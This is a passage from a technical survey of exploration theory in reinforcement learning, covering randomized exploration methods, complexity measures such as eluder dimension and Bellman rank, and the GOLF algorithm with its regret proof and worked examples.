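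Kitamura and colleagues try to keep this advantage with a small change to Thompson sampling. They replace the noise $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1/2}\xi$ in an action's value, where $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian vector, with its absolute value. For a fixed action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1/2}\xi\right| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\; u,$$

so after rescaling by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ the average perturbation equals the bonus. The method is then optimistic in expectation, and the proof no longer needs a separate treatment of pessimistic rounds. Each round costs two linear maximisations, one for $\xi$ and one for $-\xi$. The regret bound is still $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$, because the identity holds for a fixed action and the learner picks its action after seeing the noise. Taking the maximum over a growing number of suitably scaled draws recovers the bonus in the limit, but a regret bound for a finite number of draws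 remains open.

Ensemble sampling faces the same barrier. It maintains several models, each fitted to its own perturbed copy of the data, instead of drawing fresh samples from the posterior. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) proves that about $d\log T$ models suffice for regret of order $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$, which matches the general bound for Thompson sampling.

Better rates are possible when the geometry is favourable. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) shows that uninflated sampling can lose its constant probability of optimism when the learner has the wrong prior or noise distribution. It also shows that less inflation suffices if the estimation error spreads evenly over all directions, because only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the error's length then lies along the optimal action. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) proves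 regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ for Thompson sampling without inflation when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, like a ball. Both results are for bandits, and their proofs do not cover arbitrary action sets or the propagation of noise through $H$ steps.

In tabular problems, randomized methods can now match the regret of bonus-based methods. The version of RLSVI that Belomestny and colleagues analyse scales its noise variance with $SH^3$, and its regret has a suboptimal dependence on both $S$ and $H$. They also report a "single-seed" variant, SSR, whose regret matches the lower bound of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAT}$. It shares one random draw across the perturbations in an episode, so a favourable draw raises all the values together, much as a bonus would. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) avoids refitting to all past data by keeping a Gaussian distribution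 for each state-action pair and updating its mean with a running average. Its regret is of order $H^{2.5}\sqrt{SAT}$, a factor of $H$ above the lower bound.

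## Measuring how hard a problem is to explore

With $d$ linear features, a determinant limits how often the learner can be uncertain about the action it takes. A class of neural networks has no such determinant, but we can still count how many times in a row a candidate can fit all the past data and then be badly wrong on the next point. The measures in this section count this in different ways.

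The size of the class doesn't measure how hard it is to explore, because a small class can still be hard to learn, as the lower bound in the first section showed. This happens even in a bandit with $n$ actions and $n$ candidates, where each candidate predicts a reward of 1 for its own action and 0 for all others. Here $\log|\mathcal{F}| = \log n$ is small, but the learner can only try the actions one by one. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, describe the continuous version, with one rewarding action hidden uniformly in $[0,1]$, where every algorithm has the maximal Bayesian regret $T$. Regret bounds therefore contain two factors, one for the size of the class and one for the difficulty of exploring it. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026), for example, treats cardinality and eluder dimension as separate quantities for finite classes.

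### A sequence of surprises

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension by imagining an opponent, the eluder, who shows the learner poorly understood actions for as long as possible. We use a variant from Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, which is never larger than the original. Fix a true function $f^\star$ in the class and a scale $\varepsilon$. A sequence of surprises is a list of points and candidates $(x_1, f_1), \dots, (x_m, f_m)$ such that, for every $i$,

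$$|f_i(x_i) - f^\star(x_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j<i} \left(f_i(x_j) - f^\star(x_j)\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Each candidate nearly agrees with the truth on all earlier points together, yet errs by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new one. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest such list, over all choices of $f^\star$ and all scales above $\varepsilon$. (The original definition allows any two members of the class in place of $f_i$ and $f^\star$.)

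The three candidates from the first section were $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ and $C = (0.4, 0.6)$, with $C$ true. At scale 0.1, the list can begin with action 1 and candidate $A$, which errs there by 0.5. Action 2 is a second surprise, because candidate $B$ is exactly right on action 1 but wrong by 0.2 on action 2. The list cannot be longer, since Li and colleagues show that the dimension is at most the smaller of the number of points and $|\mathcal{F}| - 1$, which are both 2 here. At scale 0.5 the dimension falls to 1, whichever candidate is true, because the only disagreement larger than 0.5 is the 0.6 between $A$ and $B$ on action 2. The order of the actions also matters. With $C$ true and a scale of 0.1, a list that begins with action 2 stops there, because $A$, the only candidate that errs on action 1, errs by 0.4 on action 2 and so no longer fits the past.

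The definition uses the worst order of points, so it can overstate how hard a problem is to explore. Li and colleagues discuss threshold functions on the points $1, \dots, n$, where $f_i(x)$ is 1 if $x \ge i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true function is 0 everywhere. Going through the points from left to right gives $n$ surprises, since $f_i$ is correct on the first $i-1$ points and wrong on point $i$. A learner that started with point $n$ would rule out every $f_i$ at once.

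Russo and Van Roy use the dimension to count uncertain rounds. Suppose the confidence set contains the functions whose total squared distance from the best fit, over past actions, is at most $\beta$. Let the width $w_t$ be the largest disagreement within the set about the action taken in round $t$. Then

$$\#\{t \le T : w_t > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\right) \dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon).$$

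The proof is a pigeonhole argument. If $w_t > \varepsilon$, two functions in the set disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new action, although their total squared disagreement on past actions is at most $4\beta$. An action depends on a group of earlier ones if close agreement on the group forces close agreement on that action. Each group on which the new action depends must therefore account for more than $\varepsilon^2$ of the past disagreement, so there are fewer than $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$ such disjoint groups. But a long list of actions must contain one that depends on many disjoint groups, because a group in which no action depends on the ones before it has at most $\dim_E$ members. This limits the number of rounds with $w_t > \varepsilon$, and summing over scales $\varepsilon$ bounds the total width by order $\sqrt{\dim_E \beta T}$, up to logarithms and lower-order terms. The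 argument replaces the elliptical-potential argument, with $\dim_E$ in place of $d$.

### Linear, generalized linear and ReLU classes

The dimension of a vector space is the length of the longest list of vectors in which each is linearly independent of those before it. The eluder dimension replaces linear independence with an approximate notion that also applies to nonlinear functions. For bounded linear functions of $d$ features, it equals $d$ up to logarithmic factors. It also stays small for generalized linear functions $\sigma(\phi^\top\theta)$ if the slope of the link function $\sigma$ is bounded away from zero.

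The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function $\max\{z, 0\}$, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of ReLU neurons can be exponential in the number of features. For example, there are 196,560 unit vectors in 24 dimensions with pairwise inner products of at most 1/2. For each such vector $v$, the neuron $\max\{v^\top x - 1/2,\, 0\}$ equals 1/2 at $x = v$ and 0 at all the others. If the true function is zero everywhere, observing it at some of these vectors doesn't rule out a value of 1/2 at any of the rest. A single neuron with 25 parameters therefore has eluder dimension at least 196,560, while a linear class with 25 parameters has dimension 25 up to logarithmic factors.

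Foster and Rakhlin find this result "a bit disappointing", but note that a different algorithm can do better on a single neuron. Suppose the learner may choose any input in the unit ball and the neuron has no separate bias. Since $\max\{z,0\} - \max\{-z,0\} = z$, subtracting the mean response to $-x$ from the mean response to $x$ gives $\theta^\top x$. The learner can therefore estimate all the weights from $2d$ inputs, repeating each to average out noise. If the learner can choose only from the list above, no algorithm avoids the difficulty.

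Function classes with small eluder dimension include more than low-dimensional generalized linear models. Li and colleagues construct classes with eluder dimension $d$ for which any generalized linear representation requires at least exponentially many features in $d$, whatever the monotone link.

### Bellman rank, with two choices of action

The eluder dimension ignores the environment. Bellman rank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, also uses the transitions. For each step $h$, imagine a matrix with a row for each candidate $g$ whose greedy policy collects data and a column for each candidate $f$ under test. The entry is the average Bellman error of $f$ on the states that $\pi_g$ reaches. There are two versions, which differ in the action at step $h$:

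$$\text{Q-type:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\left[\mathcal{E}_h(f; s_h, a_h)\right], \qquad \text{V-type:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi_g}\left[\mathcal{E}_h(f; s_h, \pi_f(s_h))\right].$$

The data-collecting policy chooses the action in the Q-type version, and the candidate under test chooses it in the original V-type version. The two versions agree when $f = g$, the case used in the regret formula. The Bellman rank is the smallest $d$ for which every entry is an inner product $\langle X_h(g), W_h(f) \rangle$ of $d$-dimensional vectors, where $X_h(g)$ depends only on the data-collecting policy and $W_h(f)$ only on the candidate. If a candidate has zero average error under $d$ policies whose vectors $X_h$ are linearly independent, it has zero average error under all the others.

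Which version is small depends on where the linear structure lies. Suppose that the Bellman errors are linear in known features, so that $\mathcal{E}_h(f; s, a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w_f$. The Q-type entry is then $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}[\phi(s_h,a_h)]^\top w_f$, and the rank is at most $d$. The V-type entry contains $\phi(s_h, \pi_f(s_h))$, which mixes the two policies, so its rank can be much larger. Now suppose instead that the transitions factor as $\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s')$, but the learner does not know $\phi$ and the candidates are nonlinear. The V-type entry at step $h$ is

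$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\left[\phi(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\right]^\top \int \mathcal{E}_h(f; s, \pi_f(s))\, d\mu(s),$$

which again has rank at most $d$. In the Q-type entry, $\pi_g$ would appear inside the integral, and the factorisation would fail.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Linear Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Spaces*, give a contextual bandit that separates the two sharply, in a construction they credit to Dann. There are $N$ equally likely contexts, and in each of them action 1 has reward 0 and action 2 has reward 0.5. Candidate $f_i$ is correct except in context $i$, where it predicts a reward of 1 for action 1. Its greedy policy takes action 1 only there. For $N = 3$, the error matrices of the three wrong candidates are

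$$\text{Q-type:}\;\; \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{V-type:}\;\; \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The policy of $f_j$ takes the revealing action only in context $j$, so under the Q-type definition its data contain no evidence against the other candidates. In general the Q-type rank is at least $N$. The V-type rank of any contextual bandit is 1, because the learner's policy has no influence on the context. So Q-type measures can miss problems with only two actions and realizable rewards, which supervised regression combined with random choice of actions would handle easily. (Each mistake is worth only $1/N$ on average here, so the large rank matters only at accuracies finer than that.)

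Under V-type structure, the learner must test each candidate on the action that candidate ranks highest, and it usually gets the data by taking a uniformly random action at step $h$. Known sample-complexity bounds then grow with the number of actions, while Q-type bounds do not.

### Bellman eluder dimension and the bilinear class

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, combine Bellman rank with the eluder dimension by applying the idea of surprises to average Bellman errors. Distributions over states and actions take the place of single points. A distribution $\nu$ is a surprise after $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$ if some candidate $f$ satisfies

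$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_i}[\mathcal{E}_h(f; s, a)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\mathcal{E}_h(f; s, a)]\right| > \varepsilon.$$

The Bellman eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which each is surprising given those before it, maximized over steps $h$ and scales of at least $\varepsilon$. The distributions come either from the candidates' greedy policies or from single state-action pairs, and a problem counts as easy if the dimension is small for either choice. The V-type version uses distributions over states and takes the action from the candidate's greedy policy.

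If the Bellman rank is $d$, the Bellman eluder dimension is at most of order $d$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the class is complete, the Bellman eluder dimension is at most the largest eluder dimension of any $\mathcal{F}_h$. This is because completeness places both $f_h$ and $\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$, so a Bellman error is a difference of two members of $\mathcal{F}_h$, which is what the original eluder dimension measures. The Bellman eluder dimension can also be small when both of the other measures are large, since for every $m$ there is a problem with Bellman eluder dimension at most 5 whose eluder dimension and Bellman rank are both at least $m$.

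The bilinear class, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the inner product of Bellman rank but allows other measures of error. In the Q-type form it asks for vectors $W_h$ and $X_h$, possibly infinite-dimensional, and a discrepancy function $\ell_f$ such that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[\mathcal{E}_h(f; s_h, a_h)]\right| \le \left|\langle W_h(f) - W_h(f^\star),\, X_h(f)\rangle\right|,$$
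$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[\ell_f(g)]\right| = \left|\langle W_h(g) - W_h(f^\star),\, X_h(f)\rangle\right|.$$

The inequality bounds a candidate's Bellman error on its own path, and the equality lets the learner test any other candidate $g$ on the same data. The bounds use the information gain instead of $d$. The information gain is the largest possible value of $\log\det(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_t x_t x_t^\top)$ over $T$ vectors $x_t$ of the form $X_h(f)$. The elliptical-potential argument also uses a log-determinant.

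The extra freedom helps with model classes such as linear mixture models, where the transition distribution is a weighted average of known distributions with unknown weights. The Bellman error of a candidate model $g$ depends on both its weights and its own value function, so it is not linear in the weights. If the learner instead measures how well $g$ predicts the next-step value function of the candidate $f$ used to collect the data, the value function is fixed and the error is linear in the weights of $g$.

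Neither the bilinear class nor the Bellman eluder dimension framework contains the other. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi explain that the bilinear class allows more general errors and covers model-based problems that the Bellman eluder dimension does not. The Bellman eluder dimension measures complexity more generally because it needs no inner product, so it covers function classes of low eluder dimension that the bilinear class misses. Both apply to generalized linear functions of $d$ features, but the Bellman eluder dimension is about $d$, while the effective dimension under a generalized version of the bilinear class is at least about $d^2$.

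### Bounding new error by past error

The measures so far are counts or ranks, which a proof must still convert into a bound on regret. The online decoupling coefficient of Dann and colleagues starts from the inequality that the proof needs. (Its name comes from a single-round coefficient that Zhang defined for feel-good Thompson sampling.) Let $f^t$ be the candidate that the learner follows in episode $t$, and define

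$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(f_1^t(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_t}(s_1)\right), \qquad P = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\mathcal{E}_h(f^t; s_h, a_h)^2\right].$$

$N$ is the new prediction error, the total gap between the values that the candidates promise and the values that their policies earn. By the telescoping formula, it equals the sum of each candidate's Bellman errors on its own path. $P$ is the accumulated past error, which measures how badly each candidate fits the data from the episodes before it. For a given $\mu > 0$, the online decoupling coefficient is the smallest $K$ such that every sequence of candidates satisfies

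$$N \;\le\; \mu P + \frac{K}{4\mu}.$$

In the three-candidate example, the worst sequence follows $A$ for a while and then $B$, because the data collected under $A$ do not count against $B$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the worst case is 20 episodes of $A$ and 50 of $B$, which gives $N = 10 + 10$ and $P = 47.5 + 49$, so $K = 0.4 \times (20 - 9.65) = 4.14$. As $\mu$ shrinks and $T$ grows, $K$ approaches 4, which is twice the eluder dimension.

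The generalized eluder coefficient of Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *GEC*, is the smallest $K$ such that every sequence satisfies

$$N \;\le\; \sqrt{K P} + 2\sqrt{KHT} + \varepsilon H T,$$

where $P$ may now use a different error and a different data-collecting policy. The last two terms are a burn-in cost, usually of lower order. The two definitions share one form, because

$$\sqrt{KP} = \min_{\mu > 0}\left(\mu P + \frac{K}{4\mu}\right).$$

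If the decoupling inequality holds for all $\mu > 0$ with the same $K$, choosing the best $\mu$ gives the square-root version without any burn-in term. Dann and colleagues' bound for linear MDPs holds only for $\mu \le 1$. This restriction matters only when $P < K/4$, and then $\mu = 1$ gives $N \le K/2$, which is a kind of burn-in term.

Under either version, a good fit to past data implies low prediction error. If each candidate's squared Bellman errors on past data sum to at most $\beta$ at every step, then $P \le \beta H T$, and $N$ is at most $\sqrt{K\beta HT}$ plus the burn-in. For an optimistic learner, $N$ also bounds the regret. The version with $\mu$ is convenient for posterior sampling because it is linear in $N$ and $P$, so it still holds after averaging over random draws.

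Dann and colleagues bound their coefficient by $2dH(1 + \ln(2HT))$ for linear MDPs. With $d = H = 10$ and a million episodes, the bound is about 3,600. For a generalized linear class whose link function has slopes between $k$ and $k'$, the bound grows by a factor of $(k'/k)^2$. More generally, the coefficient is at most of order $H \log T$ times the Q-type Bellman eluder dimension. The factor of $H$ appears because $N$ and $P$ sum over steps, while the Bellman eluder dimension is a maximum over steps.

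Dann and colleagues left open whether low V-type Bellman rank makes their coefficient small. Zhong and colleagues handle V-type problems by changing the data that define $P$. The learner follows $\pi_i$ up to step $h$ and then takes a uniformly random action. If the V-type Bellman eluder dimension is $d$, their coefficient is at most $2dAH\log T$, compared with $2dH\log T$ for Q-type. For a Q-type bilinear class, the coefficient is at most twice the information gain, and the V-type bound has an extra factor of $A$. The coefficient also covers classes of models, including some with hidden states, when error is measured as the distance between predicted and true transition distributions instead of as Bellman error. *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (2022) uses another decoupling coefficient for models. This coefficient appears only in the analysis, and the paper relates it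 to the decision-estimation coefficient of Foster and colleagues.

### Which classes contain which

The table combines results from Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi; Agarwal and Zhang; and Li and colleagues. All entries omit logarithmic factors. Low inherent Bellman error means the Bellman update of a linear function is always close to linear, and that row assumes the error is zero. The low-rank row covers transitions that factor through $d$ features unknown to the learner. A reactive POMDP is a problem with hidden states in which the optimal value depends only on the current observation.

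| Problem class | Contains | Eluder dimension | Q-type Bellman rank | V-type Bellman rank | Low Bellman eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | | $SA$ | at most $SA$ | at most $S$ | Both types |
| Linear MDP | Tabular | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ | Both types |
| Low inherent Bellman error | Linear MDP | $d$ | $d$ | Can be arbitrarily large | Q-type |
| Generalized linear, complete | Low inherent Bellman error | $d$, times a slope factor | Can be large | Can be large | Q-type |
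| Low-rank, nonlinear candidates | Linear MDP | No general bound | No general bound | $d$ | V-type |
| Finite actions, rich observations | Contextual bandits, reactive POMDPs | No general bound | Can be large | 1 for contextual bandits, low for reactive POMDPs | V-type |

The generalized eluder coefficient is small in every row of the table, provided that the number of actions is small in the last two. This makes it the broadest of these measures, but the analyst must find a suitable pair of error and data-collecting policy for each new problem. The table covers only exploration. Most algorithms that use these measures also need completeness, which a low dimension does not guarantee.

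### A localised dimension for logistic models

The ordinary eluder dimension of logistic models is small in $d$ but misleading in other respects. Suppose that action $a$ has mean cost $1/(1+e^{-a^\top\theta})$, where $a$ has length at most 1 and $\theta$ has length at most $R$. The slope of this curve is 1/4 at $a^\top\theta = 0$ and about $e^{-R}$ at $a^\top\theta = \pm R$. Standard bounds contain a factor $\kappa$ of order $e^R$, the inverse of the smallest slope.

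This factor does most damage when the best action has a very low cost $c^\star$. The learner then sees little noise near the optimum, and one would hope for a first-order bound, in which regret scales with $\sqrt{c^\star T}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. If $c^\star$ is about $e^{-R}$, a factor that grows exponentially with $R$ can cancel the gain. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that such growth is unavoidable for the ordinary dimension, which they apply to each candidate's expected excess loss over the truth. Their lower bound is

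$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\, e^{b/4300}, \qquad b = \min\{\lfloor R \rfloor,\, d-1\}.$$

The constant is so small that, with $R = d-1$, the bound exceeds 1 only once $R$ reaches about 6,000. The result is therefore more relevant to asymptotic growth than to any practical logistic model.

The localised eluder dimension can avoid the factor of $\kappa$ by allowing only scales between $\varepsilon$ and a cap $\sigma$. The ordinary dimension takes the longest list of surprises over all scales above $\varepsilon$, including large ones, where candidates may be far from the truth and the curve may have a very different slope. When $\sigma$ is at most of order $1/\kappa$, the surprises come only from candidates close to the truth on the relevant actions. The slope is nearly constant there, so the model behaves almost linearly, and the localised dimension is of order $d\log(1 + R^2/\varepsilon)$.

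For logistic bandits, this removes $\kappa$ from the leading term of the regret bound, which becomes $d\sqrt{R\,c^\star T}$ up to logarithms. The factor $e^R$ still appears in an additive term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. But if $c^\star$ is about $e^{-R}$, the additive term is larger than the leading term until $T$ is of order $e^{3R}$, which is about $3 \times 10^6$ for $R = 5$ and $10^{13}$ for $R = 10$, even before counting polynomial factors.

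Earlier work on logistic bandits also moved $\kappa$ out of the leading term by running a warm-up phase that shrinks the confidence set before the main algorithm starts. Bakhtiari and colleagues localise only in the proof. This matters for longer episodes, where the learner cannot run such a warm-up because it cannot visit state-action pairs at will. Their reinforcement-learning bound replaces the Bellman eluder dimension with a sum of localised dimensions over the $H$ steps, for problems whose total cost per episode is at most 1. It requires realizability, a form of completeness, and a loss suited to small costs, such as the log loss, because squared loss cannot give first-order bounds.

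## Optimism over a confidence set of value functions

A low Bellman eluder dimension limits how often a candidate value function can fit all past data and still have a large Bellman error on the states its own greedy policy visits. To exploit this, an algorithm must follow only candidates that fit the past data, and it must never discard the optimal value function. GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced together with the dimension, tests each candidate against its own Bellman update and, among those that pass, follows the one that predicts the highest value from the initial state.

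### One episode of GOLF

Before episode $t$, the learner has $t-1$ transitions $(s_h^i, a_h^i, r_h^i, s_{h+1}^i)$ for every step $h$. For a candidate $f$ and any function $g$ of step-$h$ states and actions, the squared temporal-difference loss is

$$L_h(g, f_{h+1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \left( g(s_h^i,a_h^i) - r_h^i - f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i) \right)^2,$$

where $f_{h+1}(s)$ again means $\max_a f_{h+1}(s,a)$. The loss compares a prediction at one step with the reward plus the candidate's own prediction at the next. GOLF keeps the candidates

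$$\mathcal{B}_t = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L_h(f_h, f_{h+1}) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}_h} L_h(g, f_{h+1}) + \beta \;\text{ for all } h \right\}.$$

The minimum on the right is the loss of the function that best fits the same targets, and $\beta$ is the confidence radius. The algorithm picks the candidate $f^t$ in this set with the highest initial value $f_1(s_1)$, follows its greedy policy for a whole episode, and adds one new transition to each step's dataset. The first episode starts with no data, so every candidate is in the set.

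Fitted Q-iteration, a classical method, works backwards and always takes the best fit as $f_h$. GOLF allows any $f_h$ whose loss is within $\beta$ of the best fit's loss, and uses this slack for optimism. A slightly higher $f_H$ raises the targets at step $H-1$, which permits a higher $f_{H-1}$, and so on back to the first step. GOLF must therefore choose all $H$ functions jointly, and no efficient way to do this is known in general.

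### The double-sampling problem

It would be simpler to keep every candidate with a small loss, but the loss also contains noise from the random next state. Write $y_i = r_h^i + f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)$ for the target. Given the state and action, its mean is the Bellman update $\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f_h - y_i)^2\right] = \left(f_h - \mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y_i).$$

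The learner wants to estimate the squared Bellman error, the first term on the right. The variance depends on the candidate's own next-step values, so it differs between candidates and can reverse their ranking. If the learner could draw two independent next states from the same state and action, giving targets $y$ and $y'$, the mean of $(f_h - y)(f_h - y')$ would equal the squared Bellman error. The need for two draws gives the double-sampling problem its name. In a large state space, the learner may never see the same state twice, so it may not get a second draw.

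Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to one of two states with equal probability. Their true values are 1 and 0, so the action is worth 0.5. A wrong candidate value function assigns 0.7 to both states and 0.9 to the action.

| | True function | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the action | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bellman update | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Squared Bellman error | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mean loss per visit | 0.25 | 0.04 |
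| Mean loss of the best fit to the same targets | 0.25 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.04 |

The wrong candidate looks better than the true value function because its raw loss is one-sixth as large. Subtracting the best-fitting loss removes the variance from both columns and leaves the squared Bellman errors.

The last two rows depend on the class for this step containing 0.7, which completeness guarantees. If the class contained only 0.5 and 0.9, both would miss the wrong candidate's targets by 0.2, and the best fit would have the same loss as the candidate, 0.04. The difference would then be zero, and no amount of data from this step would remove the candidate.

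Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi also allow the minimum to range over a separate class $\mathcal{G}_h$, provided that it contains the Bellman updates of all candidates for step $h+1$. This makes completeness less fragile, because the functions in $\mathcal{G}_h$ are used only for comparison, so their own updates need not be in the class. Enlarging $\mathcal{G}_h$ can only make the condition easier to satisfy, but it requires a somewhat larger radius.

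### The three candidates again

In the one-step example of the first section, the candidates were $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ and the true function $C = (0.4, 0.6)$. Set the radius to 2.5 and ignore the noise in the rewards. GOLF starts with $A$, which predicts a reward of 0.9 for action 1, and takes that action. Each pull returns 0.4 and adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the loss of $A$, while $B$ and $C$ fit perfectly. After ten pulls the loss of $A$ is exactly 2.5, so $A$ stays in the set. The eleventh pull raises the loss to 2.75, and GOLF drops $A$. The regret so far is $11 \times 0.2 = 2.2$.

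$B$ now predicts the highest value, and its greedy action is action 2. It predicts 0.8 where the true mean is 0.6, so each pull adds 0.04 to its loss, and GOLF removes it from the confidence set after 63 pulls. These rounds add no regret because action 2 is the best action, and the total regret stays at 2.2 forever.

The Bellman errors over the same 74 rounds add up to $11 \times 0.5 + 63 \times 0.2 = 18.1$. The regret proof bounds this larger number because it drops the initial gap, so the bounded sum includes the error from every round in which $B$ was wrong but caused no regret.

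The radius determines how long a wrong candidate stays in the confidence set. Its theoretical value is a constant times $\log(|\mathcal{F}|TH/\delta)$. With three candidates, 1,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, this logarithm is about 11. Even with a constant of 1, $A$ would remain in the set for 45 rounds and add 9 to the regret.

### The regret proof

**The truth stays in the set.** Let $e_i$ be a candidate's Bellman error at the $i$-th data point, and let $\xi_i = y_i - \mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$ be the noise in the target. The candidate's excess loss over its own Bellman update is

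$$(f_h - y_i)^2 - (\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1} - y_i)^2 = (e_i - \xi_i)^2 - \xi_i^2 = e_i^2 - 2e_i\xi_i.$$

The excess loss has mean $e_i^2$ and variance at most a constant times $e_i^2$, so a candidate with small errors also has little noise in its excess loss. If $S = \sum_i e_i^2$, Freedman's inequality (a concentration bound for sums of dependent noise terms) shows that the total noise is at most of order $\sqrt{S\iota} + \iota$, where $\iota = \log(|\mathcal{F}|TH/\delta)$ makes the bound hold for all candidates, steps and episodes at once. An ordinary concentration bound would give order $\sqrt{T\iota}$, and a radius of that size would give a much worse regret rate.

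For $Q^\star$, the Bellman update at step $h$ is $Q_h^\star$. If another candidate $g$ has total squared distance $S$ from $Q_h^\star$ on the data, then its loss minus that of $Q_h^\star$ is at least $S - c(\sqrt{S\iota} + \iota)$, where the subtracted term bounds the noise. This difference is never below a constant times $-\iota$, so a radius $\beta$ of order $\iota$ keeps $Q^\star$ in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chosen candidate $f^t$ then has $f_1^t(s_1) \ge V_1^\star(s_1)$, and the regret is at most the sum of the Bellman errors of $f^t$ along the path its greedy policy follows.

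**Survivors have small past errors.** By completeness, $\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$ is one of the functions over which GOLF takes the minimum. A candidate in the set therefore has an excess loss over its own update of at most $\beta$. Combining this with the noise bound gives $S - c(\sqrt{S\iota} + \iota) \le \beta$, and so $S$ is of order $\beta$. The same holds when the errors are averages under the past policies:

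$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\mathcal{E}_h(f^t; s_h, a_h)^2\right] \le O(\beta).$$

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi state this inequality for the candidate that GOLF plays in each episode. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) proves a counterpart for every function in a likelihood-based confidence set. This version suits a posterior sampler because the sampler may draw any function in the set.

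**The dimension limits new errors.** By the pigeonhole argument of the previous section, the average Bellman error on the new path can exceed $\varepsilon$ in at most about $(\beta/\varepsilon^2 + 1)d$ episodes, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension. If the $T$ errors at step $h$ are sorted from largest to smallest, the $k$-th error is at most of order $\sqrt{d\beta/(k-d)}$ for $k > d$, and these errors sum to at most order $\sqrt{d\beta T}$. The $d$ largest errors add at most $d$, because all values lie between 0 and 1.

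Adding up the $H$ steps gives the theorem. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le O\left( H \sqrt{d\,T \log(|\mathcal{F}|TH/\delta)} \right).$$

If each step's reward can be as large as 1, the bound grows by a factor of $H$. For infinite classes, a covering number (the size of the smallest set that approximates every member) replaces $|\mathcal{F}|$. Each constraint involves only two neighbouring steps, so the bound can use the size of the class at a single step. The usual conversion gives a PAC guarantee after about $H^2 d \log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

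For linear functions of $d$ features, both the dimension and the logarithm of the covering number are about $d$, so the regret is of order $dH\sqrt{T}$. On the same reward scale, LSVI-UCB has regret of order $d^{1.5}H\sqrt{T}$. GOLF avoids the extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ because its targets come from members of the class and contain no bonus. Its radius therefore has to account only for the class, while LSVI-UCB's radius must also account for a $d \times d$ matrix inside the bonus.

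### Replacing the squared loss

The first two steps of the proof rely mainly on one property of the squared loss, that the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. Bakhtiari and colleagues assume this property directly. Their algorithm, $\ell$-GOLF, is GOLF with a general loss. Because they work with costs, it follows the surviving candidate with the lowest predicted initial cost. To get smaller regret when the optimal cost is small, they also assume a "triangle condition", which requires the expected excess loss to be at least a constant times $(p-q)^2/(p+q)$ when a candidate predicts $p$ and its Bellman update is $q$.

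The squared loss fails this condition when costs are close to zero. Suppose a candidate predicts a cost of 0.02 and the true mean of a yes-or-no cost is 0.01. The expected excess squared loss is 0.0001 per observation, so the candidate would stay in a confidence set of radius 2.5 for about 25,000 observations. Under the log loss, the expected excess is about 0.0031 per observation, so with the same radius the candidate would stay for only about 800.

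If the localised eluder dimension is $d$ at every step, the leading term of $\ell$-GOLF's regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{d\beta\, v^\star T}$, where $v^\star$ is the optimal expected cost of an episode. This is GOLF's rate times $\sqrt{v^\star}$, so an optimal cost of 0.01 makes the leading term ten times smaller. Changing the loss does not make it any easier to search for an optimistic candidate.

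### Optimism at the start or everywhere

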